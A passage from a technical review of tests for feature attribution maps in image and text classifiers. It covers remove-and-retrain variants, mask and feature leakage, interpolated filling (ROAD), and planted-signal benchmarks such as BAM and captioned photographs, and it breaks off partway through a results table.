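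The newer results are similar. Cai and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 pixels by the size of their integrated gradients, deleted the top 90% and retrained the head. Accuracy was 19.65%, compared with 19.12% for random deletion. On MNIST, the same procedure reduced accuracy to 11.35%, close to the 10% expected from guessing, while random deletion left it at 32.87%.

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to a model that predicts a number from tabular data, with integrated gradients and a version of SHAP. Ranking features by the size of their scores did about as well as ranking them by signed score, though it should have done better.

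The sign issue explains how a ranking can do worse than random, but not why the base methods did little better than random without their signs. It also cannot explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than squaring alone. Song and colleagues attribute some of the variation in ROAR scores to a bias toward blurry masks, which concerns the shape of the deleted region.

### Redundant features

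A faithful map can also fail ROAR because other features carry the same information, as in the NeurIPS reviewer's example of digits with a decoy in the corner. Zhou and colleagues object more generally that if the explained model uses only $x_1$ and a retrained model does equally well with $x_2$, a map that correctly highlights $x_1$ fails the test.

Redundancy can make a faithful map do worse than random. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are identical and each reveals a yes/no label, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are noise. The model relies mainly on $x_1$, gives small weights to the noise because of chance patterns in its training data, and does not use $x_2$. A faithful map therefore ranks the features $x_1, x_3, x_4, x_2$. If we delete the first three, $x_2$ remains and a retrained model gets every label right. If we instead delete three features at random from each example, half of the examples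 lose both informative features. The retrained model has to guess on those, so its accuracy is about 75%.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. They wrote that a random ranking can appear better than the best possible one when a model ignores some of its inputs, as a simple rule that looks at only a few features does. Recomputing the scores after every round of retraining solves this. They considered that unnecessary for deep networks, which can use all of their inputs, and it would have taken too much compute for an experiment as large as theirs.

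### Scoring again after every deletion

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) did recompute the scores in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, using text instead of images. Their test, recursive ROAR, has four steps.

1. Train a model and score the words in every text.
2. Replace the top-scored 10% of words with a neutral placeholder, which keeps the length of the text the same.
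3. Train a new model on the altered texts and use it to compute new scores.
4. Replace the next 10% according to the new scores, and repeat until no words are left.

The paper's example is a film review that contains the words "great" and "liked". A model might use only "great", and after that word is deleted, a new model can still classify the review as positive from "liked". Under ordinary ROAR, "liked" may remain in the data for a long time because the first model didn't use it. In the recursive version, the new model has to rely on "liked", so a faithful method gives it a high score and it is removed in the next round.

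As a check, Madsen and colleagues fitted a linear model to the 16-feature problem from the original ROAR paper and used its weights as the scores. Recursive ROAR gave these scores the same curve as the correct ranking, while ordinary ROAR made them look worse.

They then tested the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and attention weights on eight text datasets. Attention weights are numbers, computed by some language models, that set how much each word contributes to the next step. One model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence, with an attention layer on top. The other was RoBERTa, a larger transformer. They did not score attention for RoBERTa because it has many sets of attention weights and there is no agreed way to combine them.

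To summarise each curve in one number, they compare it with random deletion. If $p(r)$ is performance after deleting a fraction $r$ of the words by score, and $b(r)$ is performance after deleting the same fraction at random, the summary is approximately

$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

A method that destroyed all the useful information at once would score 100%, a random ranking scores 0%, and a negative score is worse than random. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

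| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Integrated gradients, LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated gradients, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Health records (Diabetes) | 57.4 | 11.4 | 57.9 | 26.1 |
| Artificial stories (bAbI-3) | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

No method was best for every model and dataset. Integrated gradients did worse than random on SNLI with the LSTM and better than the plain gradient with RoBERTa. It takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient, and Madsen and colleagues concluded that the extra computation was rarely worthwhile. Attention weights, which earlier studies had often judged unfaithful, were among the best methods for the LSTM on most datasets.

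Redundancy mattered on the Diabetes dataset, whose records average more than 2,000 words. The plain gradient beat random there only under the recursive test. Even that test doesn't remove every copy, because it deletes many words in each round. For RoBERTa, which reads at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), a round deletes about 51. When Madsen and colleagues deleted one token per round using integrated gradients, performance fell to 55% after ten deletions. Deleting 51 at once left it at 65%.

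A related problem, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage, also appeared in these experiments. If "bad" scores high in negative reviews, the test deletes it from them. Any "bad" that remains is in a positive review, perhaps in a phrase like "not bad", and so reveals the label. Leakage may explain why RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rose slightly when they deleted more words. They argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more.

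The recursive test moves further from the original question because, after the first round, the scores come from a new model each time. The result therefore describes how well a method works for a type of model on a task. Madsen and colleagues state that the test cannot evaluate the explanations of one particular trained model, which someone checking a cancer detector would need to do.

### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

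Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, looked for the cause in the networks themselves. Their test, DiffROAR, ranks the input values by the size of the gradient, so signs play no part. It trains one network on images that keep only the top-ranked fraction $k$ and another on images that keep only the bottom-ranked fraction $k$, then subtracts the accuracies:

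$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \mathrm{acc}(\text{top } k \text{ kept}) - \mathrm{acc}(\text{bottom } k \text{ kept})$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative result means that the values with the smallest gradients are more useful for recognising the class than those with the largest.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever fewer than about 40% of the values remained, so these rankings did worse than random even with unsigned scores. Simple fully connected networks, however, gave a positive result on photographs of house numbers and roughly zero on small pictures of clothing.

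Shah and colleagues repeated the test on adversarially trained networks. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly distorts each image to cause as much error as possible, and the network learns to classify the distorted images correctly. The gradients of these networks gave positive results on all four datasets. For three other common architectures on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the values kept, the results were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. Stronger distortions during training produced larger differences.

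The gradient formula was the same throughout, so the change must come from the networks. Ordinary networks may be sensitive to many pixels that have little to do with the class, and the gradient may measure this sensitivity correctly. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that DiffROAR, like ROAR, uses retrained networks to evaluate the explained one, so they built a dataset in which they knew where the useful information was.

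### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, always contains the same pattern of lines, so it carries no information about the label. The order of the blocks is random.

Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of these images correctly, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. Adversarially trained networks had high gradients only on the digit. Shah and colleagues then made a version with the digit always on top, and the gradients of ordinary networks stopped highlighting the null block. They call the effect feature leakage, because an attribution map highlights places where useful features occur in other images as well as where they occur in the image being explained.

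A linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an input has ten positions. One of the first five contains a signal, either $+1$ or $-1$, which gives the label, and all the other positions contain zero. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

gets every label right. Its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions, whichever one contains the signal, so four of the five highlighted positions are empty. Shah and colleagues proved that the same can be true of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, even though such a network could in principle have a different gradient for each input. When they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on this data, its gradients were equally large at all five positions. Adversarial training made the same network highlight only the position with the signal.

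In the linear example, the model works properly, and the gradient correctly shows that a signal at any of the five positions would change the output. The mistake is to read the gradient as a list of what produced this particular decision. Multiplying the gradient by the input would give the right answer here, because the empty positions contain zero. It doesn't solve the problem in BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. Shah and colleagues found that integrated gradients and four other methods also highlighted the null block.

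The null block also arguably counts as evidence, since a model can legitimately base a decision on the absence of something, as Zhou and colleagues point out. A network that checks both blocks for a digit makes some use of the block without one, so a map that highlights both may describe the network faithfully. However, blanking out the null block hardly ever changed a prediction, and a person looking at the map would probably conclude that the lines themselves mattered.

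Later work has treated leakage as a fault of the network, but findings conflict on whether adversarial training prevents it. Shah and colleagues had reported no leakage in adversarially trained networks, but *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024), using integrated gradients on BlockMNIST, found leakage in those networks also. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reduced leakage by correcting the network without changing the attribution method.

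Shah and colleagues suggest that leakage could explain some of the poor ROAR results on photographs, where objects also appear in different places. If a network's gradients are large wherever an object might have been, many of the top-ranked pixels will fall on the background. However, they could confirm leakage only in data they had built themselves.

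## What the shape of the deleted region gives away

ROAR paints the deleted pixels a flat grey so that they carry no information about the class, but the retrained network can still detect where the grey is. A grey patch with the outline of a ship shows that the image contained a ship. This problem is called mask leakage. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019), which used ROAR to test a new attribution method, mentioned that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained model extra cues. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) measured how strong those cues are and proposed a way to hide them.

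### Reading the class from the mask

Rong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A faithful map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it. The retrained network can still classify the image by which side is grey. Its accuracy stays at 100%, so ROAR gives the faithful map the worst possible score.

They describe the problem in terms of mutual information. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after deletion. Then

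$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what ROAR ought to measure. The second term is the information the mask gives by itself, and the third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known. If the grey pixels are easy to recognise, the altered image reveals the whole mask, so the third term is zero and nothing cancels the second.

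In the left-or-right example, only background remains after the deletion, so the first term is zero. The mask reveals the side, which is one bit of information. With grey filling, the total is one bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the filling looked exactly like background, the altered image would reveal nothing about the mask. The third term would then also be one bit, the total would be zero, and the retrained network could do no better than chance.

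Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone to measure how much information real masks contain. The input showed which pixels ROAR would delete but none of the pixel values. With masks from SmoothGrad applied to integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the intact images. A second, very small network learned to distinguish grey pixels from original ones with almost no errors, so the third term is close to zero in practice.

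This casts doubt on some ROAR results. For the same attribution method, accuracy after retraining was 74.94% with 10% of the pixels deleted and 74.95% with 50% deleted. A network can get almost the same accuracy from the mask alone, so the retrained networks may have been classifying the images by the attribution map. The steady accuracy therefore may not support the usual conclusion that the method highlighted nothing important.

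Even a good map can produce a mask that predicts the class. If a classifier recognises horses and ships by their shapes, faithful maps for the two classes should look different. ROAR penalises a map whose mask predicts the class, while keep-and-retrain rewards it. Among integrated gradients and its three variants, the SmoothGrad version came last under ROAR and first under keep-and-retrain. Keep-and-retrain can also reward a useless map. Rong and colleagues describe one that deletes pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. It would get a perfect score without identifying any useful feature.

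### Hiding the mask: ROAD

Their alternative is remove-and-debias (ROAD), which fills the gaps with plausible values instead of grey. It assumes that each deleted pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\text{direct}} x + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{\text{diagonal}} x$$

The first sum covers the four pixels above, below, left and right, and the second covers the four diagonal ones. Some neighbours may also be missing, so ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to spot pixels that exactly equal the average of their neighbours. Filling in pixels this way works fairly well for photographs because nearby pixels are similar. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between directly adjacent pixels is 0.89.

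The small detection network was much worse at recognising these filled-in pixels than grey ones. But Rong and colleagues ran this check only with randomly placed pixels. Attribution maps often select solid regions, and interpolating across a large gap produces a smooth patch that a network could probably learn to recognise. Rong and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images. Its output was even harder to detect, but it sometimes added new features, such as patterns on a dog's coat.

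ROAD also skips the retraining. Its filled-in images are closer to ordinary photographs, so Rong and colleagues argue that the original model can classify them directly. Evaluating integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 takes 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Skipping the retraining also answers the objection that ROAR tests a different model from the one the attribution method explained.

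The table shows how well different versions of the test agree on the ranking of eight attribution methods. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Tests compared | CIFAR-10, grey | CIFAR-10, interpolated | Food-101, grey | Food-101, interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting vs keeping top pixels, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
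| Deleting vs keeping top pixels, no retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With vs without retraining, top pixels deleted | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With vs without retraining, top pixels kept | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

On CIFAR-10, two unrelated rankings became fairly similar when the filling of the deleted region changed. The attribution maps stayed the same, so signed scores cannot explain the improvement, and mask leakage must have caused part of the earlier disagreement. Signed scores and redundant features may explain some of the remaining disagreement.

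The last two rows support skipping the retraining, since the rankings with and without it were similar on both image collections. But the distribution shift remains. With SmoothGrad on integrated gradients, the explained model and a retrained one differed by only 2 percentage points in accuracy when ROAD's filling replaced 10% of the pixels. When it replaced 90%, the explained model reached 24.55% and the retrained one 60.37%.

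In the second row, for Food-101, ROAD's rankings from deleting and from keeping the top pixels were unrelated, and they agreed less than they had with grey filling. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close together on this dataset, so small differences could change the order. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) also found that ROAD ranked eight attribution methods inconsistently when the dataset, the network or the order of deletion changed. It concluded that a ROAD ranking from one setting is not enough to choose a method for another.

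Agreement is also limited as evidence, because two tests can agree if they share the same bias. Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than important ones.

### Solid regions destroy more information

Mask leakage keeps accuracy high after deletion, but the shape of a mask can also lower it. In a revised version of their paper, presented at a 2026 ICML workshop, Song and colleagues compared deleting randomly scattered pixels, as in the usual random control, with deleting a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks, in percent, on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

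| | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.56 | 72.69 | 70.99 | 67.72 | 61.95 |
| One rectangle | 65.86 | 43.84 | 28.15 | 17.05 | 5.33 |

Neither scattered nor rectangular masks depend on the model, yet with 90% of pixels deleted, their results differ by almost 57 points. A network can estimate most scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but pixels in the middle of a large deleted rectangle have no surviving neighbours. An attribution method that produces compact masks therefore has an advantage over the usual random control, whether or not it has found anything the model uses.

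Song and colleagues show that a method can gain this advantage while losing information about the model. Suppose someone takes a finished attribution map $A$ and alters it into a new map $\tilde{A}$ without looking at the model, the image or the label. Blurring it is one way to do this. If $X$ is the image and $Z$ stands for the model and the attribution method, then

$$I(Z; \tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

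This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot create information about where the data came from. We condition on $X$ because a map also depends on the image, and we want to measure how much it reveals about the model for any given image. A test of faithfulness should therefore not give a map a better score just because someone blurred it.

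The inequality places no such limit on ROAR scores. Song and colleagues prove this with an example that has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label equals $x_1$. The attribution map is $(2, 1)$ for a model that relies on $x_1$ and $(1, 2)$ for one that relies on $x_2$, so the map shows which model produced it. Replacing the first score with the sum of the two scores, and the second with that sum minus 0.1, turns both maps into $(3, 2.9)$, which makes the models impossible to tell apart. ROAR then deletes the top-scored half of the features, which here is one feature.

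| Model relies on | Original map | Accuracy after deletion | Altered map | Accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | (2, 1) | 50% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |
| $x_2$ | (1, 2) | 100% | (3, 2.9) | 50% |

With the original maps, the retrained models average 75% accuracy. With the altered maps, ROAR always deletes $x_1$ and accuracy is always 50%. Lower accuracy counts as better, so the altered maps score better than the originals even though they contain no information about the model.

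The example is artificial, since a model that relied on $x_2$ would do no better than guessing. The alteration also works only because the label is in the first feature. If the 0.1 had been subtracted from the first score instead, ROAR would always have deleted $x_2$ and accuracy would have been 100%. Blurring is a more realistic case. It doesn't take the model into account, but it suits photographs in general because their information tends to be concentrated in connected regions.

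### Blurring finished maps

To test whether this happens with real maps, Song and colleagues altered maps in two ways before running ROAR. Gaussian filtering replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces each score with the highest score in the surrounding 3-by-3 square. They made 81 comparisons, one for each combination of three image collections (CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers), nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion.

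The Gaussian filter lowered mean accuracy in 76 of the 81 ROAR comparisons, and max-pooling did so in 74. ROAD had the same bias, with the Gaussian filter improving the score in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76. This makes sense because ROAD changes what fills the deleted region but not its shape, and interpolation cannot restore an object that is entirely missing.

These counts show the direction of the effect but not its size. Some of the differences were small, and the effect was strongest on CUB-200. The results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already so coarse that a light blur hardly changes the mask. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern earlier, when blurring their sharper InputIBA maps removed Grad-CAM's lead.

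Song and colleagues also measured how well the shape of a mask predicts its ROAR score. They used total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions in a mask, so it is lower for a compact region than for scattered dots. Across the unblurred maps, masks with lower total variation led to lower accuracy. The table gives the $R^2$ values, the share of the variance in accuracy explained by a straight-line fit to total variation.

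| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 30% deleted | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 50% deleted | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These values are very high for a quantity that ignores both the model and the content of the image, but they don't prove that shape causes the differences. Objects are compact, so a method that correctly finds the object a classifier relies on will also produce compact masks. The blurring experiment is better evidence of a bias, because it changes the shape of the mask without adding any information about the model. Song and colleagues advise researchers to report total variation alongside ROAR and ROAD scores, and do not recommend abandoning either test.

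### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad again

This bias might explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to blank out whole objects, did so much better than every other method in the original ROAR experiments. Hooker and colleagues stressed that nothing in the two methods forces them to select whole objects.

Compactness would also explain why neither squaring nor averaging was enough on its own. A single gradient map is speckled, and squaring it doesn't remove the speckle. Averaging removes much of it, but an object can still have both positive and negative scores, so the top-ranked pixels leave holes in the object. Squaring the scores first makes them all positive, and averaging them can then turn the whole object into one solid high-scoring region. This is an inference from how the methods work. Song and colleagues included both methods in their comparison but did not test whether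 compactness caused the 2019 results.

The compactness of the deleted region probably does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. On Birdsnap, deleting the top 10% of pixels according to SmoothGrad-Squared with guided backpropagation lowered accuracy by about 28 points. On CUB-200, deleting a random rectangle of that size lowered accuracy by only about 10 points more than deleting scattered pixels did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different photographs and training procedures, but it suggests that the position of the mask matters as well as its shape, since a random rectangle often misses the bird.

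Even so, a separate object detector could find the bird without any information about how the classifier works. Its solid masks might do just as well under ROAR, and they would provide a much more demanding control ranking than scattered pixels or an edge filter. Neither Hooker's team nor Song's included such a control, so it remains unclear how much of the two methods' success comes from faithfulness to the model.

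### Moving the image instead of deleting pixels

In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to deletion itself. ROAR either leaves a pixel intact or removes it completely, so it uses only the order of the scores. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in the first feature, by 2 in the second and by almost nothing in the third. One map gives the scores $(1, 2, 0)$, which match those differences, and another gives $(2, 1, 0)$. Either of the first two features is enough to tell the classes apart, so accuracy drops only after both are gone. Both maps rank these two features highest, so ROAR deletes them in the first two steps and gives both maps the same result.

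GOAR subtracts a small multiple of the attribution map from the whole image, so pixels with higher scores lose more. This leaves a faint imprint of the map, which a retrained network could learn to use, so mask leakage would return in another form. To remove the imprint, GOAR adds some noise and uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to turn the result back into a natural-looking image. It then retrains the classifier and counts how many images have been misclassified at least once as the shift grows. When Park and colleagues left out the diffusion step, every attribution method scored worse than random.

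GOAR was checked on a dataset with 64 features in which the direction separating two classes was known, and that direction was mixed with increasing amounts of noise. ROAR and ROAD gave the same result at every noise level, while GOAR gave better scores to the less noisy directions. On tabular data, GOAR also agreed better in most cases with known answers from simple, interpretable models.

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently did best under GOAR, although both had done worse than random in most of the original ROAR results. This may partly reflect a bias of GOAR's own, since a gradient is a direction in which to change an image, unlike a SHAP score, which is a share of the output. Park and colleagues acknowledge that deleting pixels is acceptable if the goal is only to rank them by importance.

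### Training on random masks

Another way to prevent mask leakage is to train the network on masks unrelated to the attribution method. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X, which trains one evaluator on inputs with randomly chosen features missing and uses it to score any selection of features. The evaluator learns to handle missing features, but because the masks are random, it can't learn to associate a mask's shape with a class.

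Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, apply a similar idea to the explained model. They continue training it on inputs with up to a fixed fraction of the features randomly removed. To test a map, they randomly remove some of its top-scored features, but never more than that same fraction of the input, which keeps the damage within the range covered by the extra training. The same adjusted model can evaluate every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each one.

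Zheng and colleagues checked whether their test could put maps in a known order. They took a map from an established method and replaced more and more of it with random noise, so each version should be worse than the last. The table shows how well two tests recovered this order when removing top-scored pixels, with 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact reverse.

| Maps | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
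| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | −0.63 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues suggest mask leakage and possible training problems as causes. A bias towards compact masks would produce the opposite result, because adding noise to a smooth Grad-CAM map breaks up its solid regions and should make its ROAR score worse. If leakage is the cause, it must have outweighed that bias here, so the net effect of a mask's shape on a ROAR score may be hard to predict for a new dataset or method.

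When the tests kept the top-scored pixels and removed the rest, both ROAR and F-Fidelity recovered the right order in all four cases. This fits Cai and colleagues' argument that keeping pixels is the more reliable version of the test. But telling a map from a noisier copy of itself is easier than comparing two different methods, where nobody knows the right order.

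## Planting a signal in images: captions, pasted objects and swapped backgrounds

Planting a signal tests attribution maps on the explained model itself, without retraining. The test has three steps.

1. Alter the training images so that one visible feature predicts the label.
2. Train a network and check, without using any attribution map, that it relies on that feature.
3. Compute attribution maps and see whether the high scores fall on the feature.

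In a simple example from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a red square in the bottom right corner of training photographs of sheep. As the share of these photographs with the square increased, the network became worse at recognising sheep in unaltered photographs, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the square. The researchers' own attribution method, which scores pixels in the training images, gave the square more importance as this reliance grew.

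The second step is the hardest, because a network may ignore a planted feature or use it along with everything else in the picture. In either case, nobody knows what a correct map would look like.

### Captions on photographs

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, planted captions to test their own method, TCAV. TCAV does not score pixels. It estimates how much a concept that people can name, such as stripes, matters to a whole class, such as zebras. It trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's internal activations on examples of the concept from its activations on random images, and takes the direction $v$ that separates them. The score is the share of images in the class for which a small step in that direction raises the class score:

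$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of images in class $k$, $a(x)$ is the activations for image $x$, and $h_k$ computes the class score from the activations.

The dataset had photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word written at the bottom. A noise level $p$ set how often a random word replaced the correct one. At $p = 0$ every cab had the caption "cab", and at $p = 1$ the captions gave no information about the class. Kim and colleagues trained four networks at different noise levels and tested them on photographs without captions. They concluded that a network used mainly the picture if its accuracy stayed high, and that it had depended on the caption if its accuracy fell.

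Accuracy stayed high for cabs at every noise level. For cucumbers, it was lower when the training captions were reliable and rose as the captions became noisier. TCAV scores followed the same pattern.

To evaluate saliency maps, Kim and colleagues recruited 50 people online and showed them maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. Each person saw four images at a time with their maps, and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. For cabs, people shown maps of the 0% noise network wrongly rated the caption as more important.

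A network with high accuracy on images without captions can classify from the picture alone, but it may still have used the caption when there was one, so the "wrong" answer for the 0% noise network may not be wrong. The 100% noise network is a clearer case, because its captions had nothing to do with the label, and people still saw no difference between picture and caption for cabs. But the experiment tested maps and viewers together. A map with slightly higher scores on the cab than on the caption could be right even if people couldn't see the difference.

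### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, used numerical scores instead of viewers. Their benchmark, BAM, uses a semi-natural dataset, meaning real images altered in a controlled way. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs, birds and backpacks, out of one photo collection and pasted them into ten kinds of scene from another, such as bedrooms, corn fields and bamboo forests. Each object covers a third to a half of the scene's size and is placed at random. The dataset has 1,000 images for each pairing of object and scene, or 100,000 in all.

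Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train two networks, an object network and a scene network. Every object appears equally often in every scene, so neither label helps predict the other. Yang and Kim checked the networks by removing one part of the image at a time. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 10%.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
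|---|---|---|
| Objects in scenes | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Objects on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scenes without objects | 9.7 | 95.5 |

An attribution map for the object network should therefore give the dog higher scores than a map of the same image for the scene network. This comparison covers only relative importance, because the scene network might still react to the dog a little, and nobody knows what score that reaction should get. Low scores on the dog do not prove a method right either, since a method that gave every pixel a zero would also produce them. For similar reasons, *XAI-Units* (2025), a later benchmark, lists BAM as a dataset without available ground truth.

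Yang and Kim also tried to vary the dog's importance by degrees. They trained ten scene networks on data in which every bamboo forest contained a dog, while the number of other scene classes with dogs ranged from none to all nine. A dog identifies the scene if only bamboo forests contain dogs, but it is no help if all scenes do. The table shows how well some of these networks recognised bamboo forests, in percent.

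| Scene classes with a dog | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the dog | 97 | 96 | 96 | 95 | 92 | 95 |
| Accuracy without the dog | 78 | 81 | 78 | 81 | 93 | 93 |

Removing the dog caused a drop of between 14 and 21 points in all six networks with dogs in up to six classes, and almost no drop in the other four. Yang and Kim describe the dog's importance as generally decreasing from left to right, but the decrease looks more abrupt than gradual.

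### The three BAM scores

All three scores use the average attribution inside a region $c$, such as the outline of the dog. If $e(f, x)$ is the map for network $f$ and image $x$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} e_i(f, x)$$

The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images. With $G_c$ for the average of $g_c$ over correctly classified images,

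$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

where the region matters more to $f_1$, for example the object network, than to $f_2$, for example the scene network. A larger difference is better.

The input dependence rate compares the scene network's attribution scores for two versions of an image, one with a pasted object and one without. The object hides part of the scene and gives the network no useful information, so that region should get a lower score when the object is there. The rate is the percentage of images where the score is lower, and a random region gives about 50%.

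The input independence rate uses an object that leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Yang and Kim start from the pixels of a dog and adjust them by gradient descent until the scores for all classes are nearly what they were without the dog, while keeping the dog recognisable. In one example the class scores moved by 0.2, measured as a distance, when the scores themselves had a length of 31.9. If $\delta$ is the adjusted dog, the rate is the percentage of images for which

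$$\frac{|g_c(f, x + \delta) - g_c(f, x)|}{g_c(f, x)} < 10\%$$

Yang and Kim chose the 10% limit by eye, as roughly the point where a viewer would notice the change in some methods' maps.

One score is not enough, because a method that always returns the same map would get a perfect input independence rate but a model contrast score of zero.

### What BAM found

TCAV had the best model contrast score, with Grad-CAM close behind. SmoothGrad came next and did better than the plain gradient it averages. In the series with dogs in more and more scenes, TCAV and Grad-CAM followed the change in accuracy closely, while the other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible in its maps whether the dog mattered or not.

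Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the best input dependence rates, so they were the least likely to give an uninformative object higher scores than the scene behind it. (TCAV has no result for this score or the next one, because it describes whole classes rather than single images.)

Yang and Kim report that most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did poorly on the input independence rate. In over 80% of images, these methods scored the region much higher once it contained the adjusted dog. The dog stood out in maps from integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, among others. Yang and Kim suggest that multiplying by the input partly explains this.

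That figure may overstate the error, because an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog. The adjustment only has to bring the dog's total effect to zero. If the dog's head raises a class score by 2 and its body lowers it by 2, the output stays the same, and a faithful map could show a positive head and a negative body. Yang and Kim kept only the positive scores, because they were looking for features that a map wrongly marks as important. Here, that would remove the body from the map and make the head's score look like an error.

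The plain gradient did well on both input scores but had a low model contrast score. It seldom highlighted an irrelevant dog, but it also highlighted the dog only weakly when the model's task was to recognise it. Yang and Kim conclude that users should choose a method based on which kind of error matters most to them. They claim only that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones, not that success on BAM carries over to ordinary photographs.

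### Dogs on bamboo, birds on sky

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted the signal in the background. They cut dogs and birds out of about 10,000 photographs and placed every dog in front of a bamboo forest and every bird in front of a sky. A small convolutional network trained on these images classified 97% of images correctly, whether they showed an animal or only the background.

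They inferred that a correct map should highlight the background, and compared the maps with two masks. The first mask gives the whole background full importance and the animal none. The second is the first multiplied by the method's own map of the same background without an animal. They compared maps and masks using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 when they are identical. The table gives averages over 190 images.

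| Method | Background mask | Mask weighted by the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.63 | 0.83 |
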